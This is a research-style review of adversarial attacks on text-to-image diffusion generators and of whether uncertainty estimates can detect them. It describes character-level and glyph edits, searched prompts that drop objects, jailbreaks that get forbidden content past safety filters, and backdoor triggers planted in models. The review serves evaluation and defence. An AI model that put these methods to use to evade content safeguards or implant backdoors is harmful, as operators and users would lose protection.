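# Adversarial attacks on text-to-image generators and whether uncertainty estimates detect them

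## What does an image generator do with a prompt, and what could it be uncertain about?

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. Most of the generators that researchers study are diffusion models, neural networks that start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. A generator may leave out an object named in the prompt, draw a stranger when the prompt names a public figure, or return an image that its operator meant to forbid. Some of these failures are accidents caused by an unclear or unusual prompt. Others come from an adversarial prompt, which someone chose or altered by search to make the generator, or a filter around it, fail.

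An uncertainty estimate is a number that should be higher when a model's output deserves less trust. Such estimates are well established for image classifiers but quite new for image generators. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong et al., 2024) describes itself as the first study to measure a generator's uncertainty with respect to its prompt. If the estimate were higher for adversarial prompts, an operator could use it to block them without a list of known attacks. Whether this would work depends on what the estimate measures, which in turn depends on how the generator turns a prompt into an image.

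### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model, a design that the open model Stable Diffusion made popular. When a user enters a prompt such as "a zebra drinking from a river", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Stable Diffusion 1.5 accepts up to 77 tokens and the newer PixArt-Σ up to 300, so the end of a long prompt can be cut off at this step.

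A text encoder then turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. A token's vector depends on both the token and other words in the prompt, which is one reason a misspelling can affect more than the misspelt word. Later models expanded this stage. For example, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder to the Stable Diffusion design and also made the denoising network three times larger.

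The image side of the model works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into the latent, a small grid of numbers, and the other expands the latent back into an image. If the compression factor is 8 along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. They did this to reduce computation, since training the strongest pixel-based diffusion models took between 150 and 1,000 GPU-days.

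To train the generator proper, the developers take the latent of a captioned image, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have a denoising network (usually of a type called a U-Net) estimate the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $\tau(c)$ the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise. This loss does not train the network to flag strange prompts, and the network returns a noise estimate for any input.

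Generation starts from a latent full of random noise, which the noise seed determines. The network estimates the noise, a sampling routine removes part of it, and the cycle repeats. Franchi and colleagues ran three of their four generators for 20 of these steps. The fourth, SDXS, is designed to generate an image in one step.

The prompt acts on every step through a mechanism called cross-attention:

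$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from positions in the latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's token vectors, and $d$ is the length of a key. For each position, the softmax gives the tokens weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of their values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots a map of the weights for each word of a prompt, including "bear" and "bird" at successive denoising steps. In the zebra picture, the weights for "zebra" should be largest where the animal is.

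One more operation, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's hold. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler extrapolates from the second through the first:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula with a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1. Franchi and colleagues used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, 4.5 for PixArt-Σ and no guidance for SDXS. Stronger guidance generally makes the images from different noise seeds more alike. Any measure of how much those images vary therefore partly reflects the guidance scale, which the operator chooses.

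After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. The same prompt with the same noise seed and settings gives the same zebra, and a new seed gives a different zebra.

A company that offers a generator to the public usually adds a prompt filter, which checks the text before generation, and an image filter, which checks the finished picture before the user receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes both. A language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the generator, and a separate monitor checks all text and image inputs as well as the output image. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the filters missed. The test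 set was fixed, so the last figure does not predict how often an attacker who adapts to the filters would succeed.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish such filters, which they call external safeguards, from internal safeguards, where developers change the generator's parameters or features to stop it from producing certain content. An attack can target the image generation itself or any of these safeguards, and a signal that detects one kind of failure may not detect the other.

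Not every product uses latent diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into a general multimodal model, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E 3 series. But Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks and defences were built on Stable Diffusion, so the published evidence is mainly about latent diffusion models.

### Doubt about a prompt and doubt about an image

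For a fixed prompt $c$, an image generator produces different images as the noise seed varies. These images follow a distribution $p_\theta(x|c)$, the probability of an image $x$ given the prompt $c$ under a generator with parameters $\theta$. Training pushes this distribution towards $p_{\text{data}}(x|c)$, the distribution of images that actually accompany such a text.

A classifier outputs the probability of each class given the input, so a low top probability is a sign of uncertainty. A diffusion model generates images from $p_\theta(x|c)$ without outputting how probable they are. Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) point out in *EMoE* that the exact log-likelihood of these images is intractable.

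Earlier work on uncertainty in diffusion models mostly measured image-level uncertainty, which concerns whether a given picture looks like the training data. Prompt-level uncertainty concerns how far one can rely on whatever the generator will produce for a given prompt. The two can easily differ. Suppose a prompt names a politician whose face was absent from the training data, and the generator returns a sharp, well-lit portrait of somebody else. The portrait is a typical image, so an image-level detector is unlikely to flag it, even though it doesn't match the prompt. Conversely, a picture of a glass zebra on the moon is odd but may be exactly what the user asked for.

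A natural way to estimate uncertainty about a prompt is to generate several images and measure how much they differ, but comparing them pixel by pixel can mislead. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a zebra whose black and white stripes swap places. Every striped pixel changes as much as possible, yet the picture still shows a zebra. If black is 0 and white is 1, the mean squared error between a striped patch and its inverse is 1, the maximum, while the error between the striped patch and a plain grey square of value 0.5 is only 0.25. By this measure, the grey square is closer to the original stripes than the swapped stripes are. Changes in brightness or contrast cause similar problems. Franchi and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a prompt should concern semantics, meaning the concepts that the prompt and the picture share, because they connect the picture to the user's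 intention.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the possible images that comes from the prompt itself, and more training data would not remove it. Franchi and colleagues give the example of "fish" mistyped as "fis". The picture may show a fish or a fist, because the prompt does not specify which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Their example is a prompt for Kishida Fumio, then prime minister of Japan, given to a model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into everyday object classes.

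Both examples simplify the real cases. In "a fis swimming in a pond", the context shows which word was meant, and a generator trained on more misspelt captions may learn to use that context, so part of the uncertainty caused by a typing error is epistemic. Franchi and colleagues also used a vision-language model, Molmo, to check whether Kishida appeared in images from their four generators. Molmo identified him in 62% to 88% of the images, depending on the generator. These figures are rough, because Molmo recognised him in only a third of real photographs, but they suggest that the generators had been trained on his face. Franchi and colleagues call their view of epistemic uncertainty intuitive and informal.

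A formal version exists. Training data $D$ do not pin down one set of parameters; many settings of $\theta$ would fit them about equally well. Averaging over those settings, the law of total variance splits the variance of the output into two parts, as Berry and colleagues set out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x|c,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(x|c,\theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[x|c,\theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

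The aleatoric term is how much the images from one model vary, averaged over the plausible models. The epistemic term is how much the models' average outputs differ from each other.

The prompt "fis" illustrates the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty if each image is reduced to a single number, 1 for a fish and 0 for a fist. If every plausible model draws a fish half the time and a fist otherwise, each model has a variance of 0.25 and all have the same mean, so the whole 0.25 is aleatoric. If instead half the models always draw a fish and the other half always draw a fist, no model has any variance of its own, but the means are 1 and 0, so the whole 0.25 is epistemic. The pooled images look the same in both cases, half fish and half fists.

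Running a single generator again with new noise seeds therefore samples only the spread within that model. In the second situation, it would draw the same thing every time, either a fish or a fist depending on the model, and an observer could mistake this consistency for knowledge. Estimating the epistemic term requires several models or a substitute for them. Berry and colleagues use separate expert components inside one generator and give them all the same starting noise. Methods that use only a single model's finished images have to assume that missing knowledge makes those images erratic or makes them fail to match the prompt. That may often be true, but it does not follow from the variance formula.

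The formula also has the zebra problem, because the decomposition is only as good as the representation of $x$ to which it is applied. The average of a fish picture and a fist picture is a smear, and we learn little about meaning from the variance around it.

### Unfamiliar, ambiguous, adversarial

A prompt can be unfamiliar, ambiguous or adversarial, and each property can occur without the other two, though discussions of failing prompts tend to conflate them. An unfamiliar prompt, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), has content that is rare or absent in the training data. An ambiguous prompt is one that several quite different images would satisfy. An adversarial prompt is one that someone searched for in order to cause a failure.

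*MAR-MAER* (2026), a paper on another family of image generators, gives "a feeling of nostalgia" as an example of a prompt with many valid readings. Its words are ordinary, and it is not an attack. A prompt can also be clear but unfamiliar to the generator. Berry and colleagues translated English captions into Finnish, including one about two teddy bears sitting in the grass, which is not vague to a Finnish reader. Across 10,000 captions, the average score for agreement between image and text was 31.39 in English and 16.41 in Finnish.

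Adversarial prompts can be ordinary and specific. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that can produce grammatical sentences about several everyday objects, which the generator fails to draw in the same image. Another attack in their survey appends five random characters to a normal prompt, making it both adversarial and odd-looking.

The first two properties depend on how a text relates to the training data or to the images that would fit it, whereas being adversarial depends on where the text came from. Two people could submit the same sentence, one after an automated search and the other by chance, and the generator would treat both identically. A score computed from the prompt and the generator therefore cannot detect intent, only traits that searched prompts happen to share, such as odd spelling or a poor match between text and image. Franchi and colleagues list their adversarial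 test prompts under aleatoric uncertainty, alongside vague and misspelt ones, but this classification does not establish that the prompts are ambiguous.

### How to score a detector

An uncertainty score becomes a detector when someone sets a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it. Three summary figures are common in the literature, and two of them depend on a choice that authors do not always state. A made-up set of ten prompts, three OOD and seven normal, can show this dependence.

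| Uncertainty score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | OOD | normal | OOD | OOD | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD prompt scores higher than a random normal one. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one OOD prompt and one normal prompt. The OOD prompt scores higher in all but two of them, because the normal prompt at 0.85 scores above the OOD prompts at 0.77 and 0.70. AUROC is therefore 19/21, or 90.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

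AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, treats one class as positive. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are positive, and recall is the share of positive prompts that the detector flags. If OOD is the positive class, we go down the list from the highest score and note the precision at each OOD prompt, which is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. Their average, a standard way to compute AUPR, is 80.6%. If normal is the positive class, we go up the list from the lowest score. The first six prompts are all normal, so the precision at each is 1. The last normal prompt is ninth, where the precision is 7/9. The average is 96.8%.

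FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. In a set this small, that means all of it. With OOD prompts as the positive class, the threshold must drop to 0.70 to catch all three, which wrongly flags one in seven normal prompts. With normal prompts as the positive class, the detector must accept every prompt scoring up to 0.85, including two of the three OOD prompts.

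| | OOD as positive | Normal as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| AUPR | 80.6% | 96.8% |
| AUPR of a random detector (approx.) | 30% | 70% |
| FPR95 | 14.3% | 66.7% |

Reversing both the classes and the score, so that low uncertainty counts towards "normal", leaves AUROC unchanged. Reversing only one of them changes it to 9.5%. An AUROC far below 50% therefore means that the score carries information but ranks the classes in the wrong order.

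Papers differ on whether normal or OOD images count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats normal images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it also accepts 95% of normal ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD samples as positive but sets its FPR95 threshold where 95% of the normal data are correctly classified. Both papers report AUPR with each class as positive, so that measure is unambiguous.

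Franchi and colleagues report one AUPR for each method and do not state which class is positive. On 2,000 vague prompts and 20,000 normal ones, a method that compares two generated images pixel by pixel has an average AUROC of 58.7%, nearly the same as the 59.0% for a method that compares a caption of the image with the prompt. However, their AUPRs are 20.9% and 92.1%, respectively. Vague prompts make up about 9% of the set and normal ones 91%, so the most likely explanation is that the positive class changed between the two rows. If so, the AUPR columns cannot be used to rank the methods against each other, and the FPR95 columns may have the same problem.

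AUPR also changes with the mix of prompts. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, a paper on biological networks, shows that tripling the negative examples leaves the ROC curve unchanged but lowers the precision-recall curve. Counting each normal prompt in the ten-prompt set three times leaves AUROC at 90.5% but lowers AUPR, with OOD as positive, from 80.6% to 63.3%. This sensitivity is useful because ROC plots can mislead when one class is rare, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Adversarial prompts are presumably rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose they make up 100 of every 100,000 prompts, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. That would look excellent on an ROC plot, but only 95 of the 5,090 alarms the operator received would be real.

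## What kinds of input make image generators fail?

Most failing prompts can be classified by whether someone searched for the failure and whether the text looks unusual. A search can be a person trying one wording after another, or a program testing thousands. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a public set of 3,412 adversarial prompts that people wrote by hand for a competition, which count as searched just as an optimiser's output does. A plainly worded request for a forbidden picture involves no search. The survey also lists 4,703 inappropriate prompts from the users of an image website. A filter should stop these, but they come from ordinary use rather than a search for failures.

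| | Looks ordinary | Looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody searched | "an animal in a garden"; "a red book and a green cup" | "a bowl of on the table"; a caption in Finnish |
| Someone searched | a fluent sentence about a cat that yields bears | a normal caption followed by five random characters |

Whether a text looks unusual depends on who or what reads it. A Finnish caption looks ordinary to a Finn. An English word with a Cyrillic "о" instead of a Latin "o" looks ordinary to everyone, but the two letters have different character codes, so the software may split the word into different tokens.

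Researchers often measure the size of an edit by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "brown" to "brownn" has a distance of 1, and so does the invisible Cyrillic letter. Changing "horse" to "house" also has a distance of 1, although both are normal words and they call for different pictures. Another measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability. (Zhang and colleagues write that higher perplexity means a more natural sentence, but on the standard definition it is the other way round.)

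### Failures that nobody searched for

A generator trained mainly on everyday photographs may draw a spiky fruit when the prompt asks for an electron-microscope image of a pollen grain. The prompt is clear and correctly spelt, but the generator's training covered little of this domain. Under-represented languages cause the same problem, as with the Finnish captions that roughly halved the agreement between image and text.

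Given a vague prompt such as "an animal in a garden", even a generator trained on many images of gardens and animals may draw a hedgehog for someone who wanted a fox. It's debatable whether this is a failure, since the hedgehog satisfies the prompt.

Spelling errors and missing words lie somewhere between these cases, as with "fis" for "fish". "A bowl of on the table" has lost its most important noun, so soup and cherries would both fit. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tests several generators on ordinary-language changes of this sort, some from simple programs and some from language models. It compares the CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches a text, before the change ($s$) and after it ($s'$):

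$$\text{robustness}=100\%\times\left(1-\frac{|s'-s|}{s}\right)$$

Robustness is 87.5% whether the match falls from 32 to 28 or rises from 32 to 36, because the formula takes the absolute difference. The score measures how much the match changes, so a high value does not mean that the original pictures were right.

Some prompts fail even though they are familiar, specific and well written, so a reader couldn't predict the failure from the text. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion had trouble drawing several objects from one prompt and giving each the right properties. For example, a request for "a red book and a green cup" may produce an image with a green book or no cup.

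Filters can also fail by accident. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for over-refusal, where a system rejects a harmless prompt. For example, a filter that reacts to the word "blood" might block a request for a picture of a nurse at a blood drive. If the filter runs before generation, the generator never receives the prompt, so an uncertainty score based on its images could not detect the mistake.

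### Prompts that someone searched for

The same kinds of typing error become adversarial when someone chooses them for their effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searches among three kinds of edit for the one that changes the pictures most while keeping the text within a set distance of the original. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) illustrates the three kinds with a prompt about a brown dog by the sea. A typo gives "brownn", a glyph edit replaces a character with one that looks similar, and a phonetic edit gives "a brown dog buy the see".

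Zhang and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues edit a prompt's keywords, such as "astronaut" and "horse", which may change the prompt's meaning. The objection is serious, because if an edit turns "horse" into "house", a generator that draws a house has made no mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest editing words that don't carry the subject, for instance by doubling a letter, so that people can agree on what the picture should show. Otherwise, some of the attacks counted as successful will be cases where the generator behaved correctly.

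Other small edits leave every original word in place. One attack in both surveys appends five characters to the prompt. One version is meant to remove a single item, so that a request for a cat and a dog produces a picture without the dog. Generators can also blend subjects that look alike. ATM, a search method for Stable Diffusion, finds such failures, including two similar animals that merge into one.

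A prompt found by search need not contain visible noise. In an example from SAGE, another search method, the original prompt asks for a photo of a cat. The search adds a short phrase about the cat tracking bears, and the generator draws bears but no cat. The new prompt is grammatical, and since it mentions bears, the error is the missing cat. An earlier attack appended unrelated words instead, and Truong and colleagues point out that a human reader would easily notice them.

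Invented words have the opposite effect, since text that means nothing to most readers still produces a recognisable subject. Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds that Raphaël Millière tested on DALL·E 2. One kind joins pieces of words from different languages. For example, joining the start of "Schmetterling" to the end of "papillon", the German and French words for butterfly, might still yield butterflies. The other kind only resembles existing words, such as a made-up name ending in "-saurus" that suggests a dinosaur. Both probably work because the text encoder processes pieces of words, which have their own visual associations. *MacPrompt* (2026) finds that words blended from several languages still evoke concepts in Stable Diffusion.

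Look-alike characters are harder to spot than invented words. According to Zhang and colleagues, a few letters from another script can shift the images towards the culture associated with that script. For instance, a Greek omicron in a request for a house might produce whitewashed walls. The same character could also get into a prompt by accident, from a bilingual keyboard or pasted text, without anyone having searched for it.

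Another class of attack starts with a target image. *RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) searches for a prompt that produces something close to that image but appears to be about something else. For example, the target might be a dog on a sofa, and the prompt might never mention a dog. A separate dataset in the survey by Zhang and colleagues contains 500 such prompts for each of ten objects, all without words directly related to the object. Liu and colleagues describe their prompts as natural, but Zhang and colleagues place RIATIG among the methods whose prompts are ungrammatical.

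A safety-directed attack must also make the system produce a picture of something it is meant to refuse. Researchers can study this without producing offensive material by declaring harmless content forbidden. If the rule is "no dogs", any prompt that gets a dog past the safeguards counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues review 14 automated attacks they call targeted, some of which use such harmless stand-ins, and only three they call untargeted. Ten of the 14 produce ungrammatical prompts, and the other four use a large language model to write the text. Odd wording may therefore be a useful warning sign for many published attacks, but it could disappear as attackers change the tools they use to write prompts.

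### Failures that enter elsewhere

An ordinary prompt can fail on certain noise seeds. Suppose a prompt for a dog produces one with five legs on 2% of seeds. A user who generates four pictures has a 7.8% chance of seeing at least one such dog. A prompt-level score that averages over seeds will hardly change, because 98% of the pictures are good. An operator would need to inspect the individual image to catch this failure.

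Attackers can also target software that rewrites prompts. Some systems use a language model to add descriptive detail to a short prompt before generation. *RAt* (Kou, Pei and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack that makes the rewriting step add a concept the attacker chose, so that "a doctor at work" might always become an elderly doctor. The generator then receives a clear, detailed prompt and may follow it perfectly.

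Generators that edit photographs take a picture as input along with the text, and an attacker can alter the picture. In one version of PhotoGuard, an early method of this kind, the search looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ to add to a photograph $x$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{target}})\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder that compresses an image into its latent, and $\eta$ is the largest permitted change to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\eta$ is 8, the photograph would look almost the same to a viewer. But if the target is a plain grey image, the photograph's latent moves towards the grey image's latent, and any edit starts from there. Truong and colleagues report that a second version, which compares final pictures instead of latents, spoils the edits more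 effectively.

The "attacker" here may be the owner of the photograph, who wants to stop others from editing it. Glaze uses a similar calculation to protect artists from imitation, with a restyled copy of the artwork as the target. Other methods alter the images that people use to fine-tune a generator on one person or style. Of the 17 adversarial attacks that Truong and colleagues list, nine alter the prompt, four alter the input image and four alter the fine-tuning images.

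A backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker plants in the model itself. When the input contains a certain trigger, the generator produces what the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. In an example from Truong and colleagues, the trigger is an emoji, and adding it to a prompt for a man wearing glasses produces a cat wearing shoes. In another, "a cup of coffee" produces a cup with one coffee chain's branding. Because the attacker has already altered the model, a user can trigger the backdoor with ordinary text and without searching for a failure, so neither of the two questions identifies a backdoor.

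Backdoor triggers can be based on a prompt's meaning as well as its wording. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, group earlier triggers into fixed words or characters and particular sentence structures. In their own attack, any prompt that combines a specific subject, action, object and scene can activate the backdoor, however it is phrased. The attack succeeded every time on the datasets they tested. The risk is practical because many people download ready-made models from public platforms.

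Attackers often plant these associations by poisoning the training data with misleading image-caption pairs, but Chen and colleagues edit the model directly, changing the cross-attention matrices that turn the prompt into keys and values. A trigger can also be a faint picture mixed into the starting noise, as in TrojDiff, which targets diffusion models that take no prompt. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on two standard image datasets and barely reduced the quality of normal outputs.

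### How the 2024 surveys divide attacks

Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by aim, by the attacker's knowledge and by how much of the text changes. An untargeted attack is meant to make the picture differ from what the clean prompt would give, while a targeted attack is meant to get forbidden content past safeguards. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit prompts and look at the results. The attacker may change characters within a word, whole words or the entire sentence.

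Truong and colleagues separate adversarial attacks from backdoors and from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a given image was in the training data. They then divide adversarial attacks by which input the attacker changes. They also define a grey-box attacker, who can see the intermediate results of denoising but not the model's parameters.

| Input | Zhang and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
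|---|---|---|
| A typing error by an ordinary user | no class of attack | no class of attack |
| The same error, chosen by search | untargeted, black-box, character level | text prompt, black-box |
| Five characters that remove the dog | untargeted, white-box, word level | text prompt, white-box, targeted |
| A prompt aimed at a chosen picture (*RIATIG*) | targeted, black-box, sentence level | text prompt, white-box in the table but black-box in the text |
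| A photograph with a faint added pattern | absent | input image, white-box |
| An emoji that sets off a planted association | absent | backdoor |
| A good prompt with an unlucky seed | absent | absent |

The word "targeted" causes the most confusion. Removing the dog is a targeted attack for Truong and colleagues, because the attacker chose what should disappear, but not for Zhang and colleagues, because no safeguard is involved. Success rates for "targeted attacks" from two papers may therefore not be comparable, since one may measure how often an object disappears from the image and the other how often a safety filter fails.

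Neither scheme sorts attacks by whether a person would notice the change. Zhang and colleagues class the five random characters as a word-level change because they form a new "word", while they class the invisible Cyrillic letter as a character-level change. Truong and colleagues group misspellings and fluent sentences together as text prompts. The white-box and black-box categories also overlap, because an attacker can build prompts with full access to an open model and then try them on a closed one, as in several attacks surveyed by Zhang and colleagues.

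Two other surveys from 2024 classify these failures differently. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, treats adversarial, jailbreak and backdoor attacks on image generators separately, and covers accidental errors, such as objects the prompt never mentioned, under a requirement that images be truthful. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) classifies consistent performance despite small input changes as robustness, and backdoors as a security problem. Separating backdoors makes sense when designing a detector, because the defender may be able to inspect or replace the model instead of judging each prompt.

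### How vulnerable are generators now?

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on state-of-the-art generators by how often they work, whether their prompts transfer to other systems, how stealthy they are, and whether the resulting pictures are toxic or don't match the request. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the generators tested. Researchers can add new attacks, generators and measures to the benchmark.

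Glentis and colleagues also collected strong adversarial prompts that work across many systems. Of these, 1,439 lead to misaligned or targeted outputs and 173 to toxic ones. The first group, about nine in ten of the prompts, may contain nothing for a safety filter to block, so the collection is useful for testing whether uncertainty scores detect wrong images as well as forbidden ones. Because the prompts were selected for working across many systems, a generator's failure rate on them would overstate its failure rate on new attempts.

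The success rate of the strongest attacks is also a poor guide to how often a generator fails in ordinary use, so an operator needs both figures. Zhang, Tang and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper on random changes to prompts that worst-case tests cannot show how robust a generator is in general. If a prompt has 1,000 possible typing errors and five of them ruin the picture, a thorough search will find one of the five and count as a successful attack. A user who makes one of the 1,000 errors at random has a 0.5% chance of ruining the picture.

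Improvements in image quality have not made generators safer against safety-directed attacks. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-source generators, nine defence methods, five filters and five attack strategies. The risks became more pronounced as the generators' image quality improved, perhaps because a generator that draws everything more accurately also draws forbidden things more accurately. No single filter recognised the full range of risky content.

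There is less evidence about commercial products. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, a 2025 paper, reports an average success rate of 85.6% across 14 generators, including versions of DALL·E and Midjourney. This rate is not comparable to OpenAI's figure of 1.09% for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, because the attack kept searching for prompts that would pass every layer of defence. *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), another safety benchmark, leaves more advanced closed-source generators to future work.

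Text-to-video generators, a newer type, share at least some of these weaknesses. *T2VAttack* (2025) tested four of them, including CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, and found that an attacker could use only a few dozen queries to find a single word change that severely disrupts the video.

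## How are failing prompts and noise seeds found?

People first looked for the ordinary mistakes of image generators by writing prompts by hand and inspecting the pictures. Two groups then automated the search. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAGE, which searches over both prompts and starting noise. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ATM, which edits only prompts. Both methods start from a plain request such as "a photo of a cat" and look for a change that makes the cat go missing. Safety-directed attacks such as UnlearnDiffAtk also use gradient searches, but to produce forbidden pictures.

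Both methods are white-box, meaning they need the generator's parameters. They use the parameters to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would make the output worse.

### An image classifier as judge

Both methods generate thousands of images, too many for a person to check, so they use image classifiers instead. If the prompt asks for a cat, the search is designed to lower the probability that a classifier assigns to "cat". This substitute for the real goal is called a surrogate loss.

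The trouble is that classifiers make mistakes too. A search can succeed by producing a perfectly good cat that the classifier fails to recognise, and Liu and colleagues found that this was mostly what happened at first. They therefore combined several models into one score:

$$\mathcal{D}(I)=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(1-2P_i(I)\right)$$

Here $P_i(I)$ is the probability that model $i$ assigns to the requested object in image $I$, and $q$ is the number of models. Each model contributes +1 if it is certain the object is absent and −1 if it is certain the object is present. SAGE searches for inputs that raise the total. The models include an ordinary classifier, an object detector and a classifier made robust to corrupted images.

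Even this group reacted too strongly to changes in style, so Liu and colleagues added a classifier trained only on object outlines. In 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it raised the share of genuine generator failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

Three human evaluators then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each image fitted its prompt, and images averaging 3 or more counted as correct. They also judged whether the prompts were natural and intelligible. ATM has no comparable check on its images, which matters when interpreting its success rates.

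### Natural prompts with the wrong content

Words are discrete, so a search can't follow a gradient in small steps from "and" to "fighting". SAGE therefore searches over vectors first and then chooses a word. Starting with "A photo of a cat", it gets at least 100 possible next words from LLaMA, a language model. It then adjusts a free vector in the next word's place so that the generator no longer draws the cat, while an extra term in the loss keeps the vector close to one of the candidates. Once the vector stops changing, SAGE appends the nearest real word and repeats the process, adding at most ten words.

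Each round also optimises a second vector for the word after next, because some words do no damage themselves but make the following word more effective. This planning seems to help, since a simpler search that tried all the candidates and kept the most damaging one each time succeeded in 6.4% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 59.8% for SAGE.

For each prompt or embedding they found, Liu and colleagues generated 100 images with random seeds. They counted a prompt as a success if more than 10% of the images failed, and an added embedding if more than 80% did. The threshold is lower for prompts because the classifiers cannot check details such as viewpoints and actions, so they miss many images that contain the requested object but get the rest of the request wrong. The table gives the human-judged results for 20 common objects, along with the outlier test for seeds.

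| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt searches that succeeded | 59.8% | 52.1% | 70.7% |
| Failing images per successful prompt | 67.5% | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| Noise searches that succeeded | 80.7% | 74.6% | 88.9% |
| Failing seeds classed as outliers | 12.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Embedding searches that succeeded | 87.5% | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| Failing images per successful embedding | 86.7% | 82.5% | 94.7% |

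Some of the prompts differ from a harmless one by a single word. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually renders "A photo of a cat and fish" correctly, but when "fighting" replaces "and", 97% of the images contain no cat, probably because the generator treats "fighting fish" as the name of a species. Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd do not make this mistake.

The prompts fall into ten groups, including specific actions, numbers, viewpoints and parts of objects. A comparison between two generators suggests that some of the failures arise in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses CLIP as its text encoder, whereas DeepFloyd uses T5-XXL, a large language model. For prompts that link a noun to a verb, such as a cat drawing a flower, the failure rate was 90.4% with Stable Diffusion and 26.5% with DeepFloyd. For prompts that link a noun to an adjective, the rates were 91.5% and 31.4%. The difference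 was much smaller for specific actions, at 66.3% and 50.1%, and DeepFloyd often drew all the right objects but distorted them. The two generators differ in more than their encoders, so T5-XXL may not account for the whole improvement. The rates also overstate how often the generators fail in ordinary use, because the prompts came from a search for failures.

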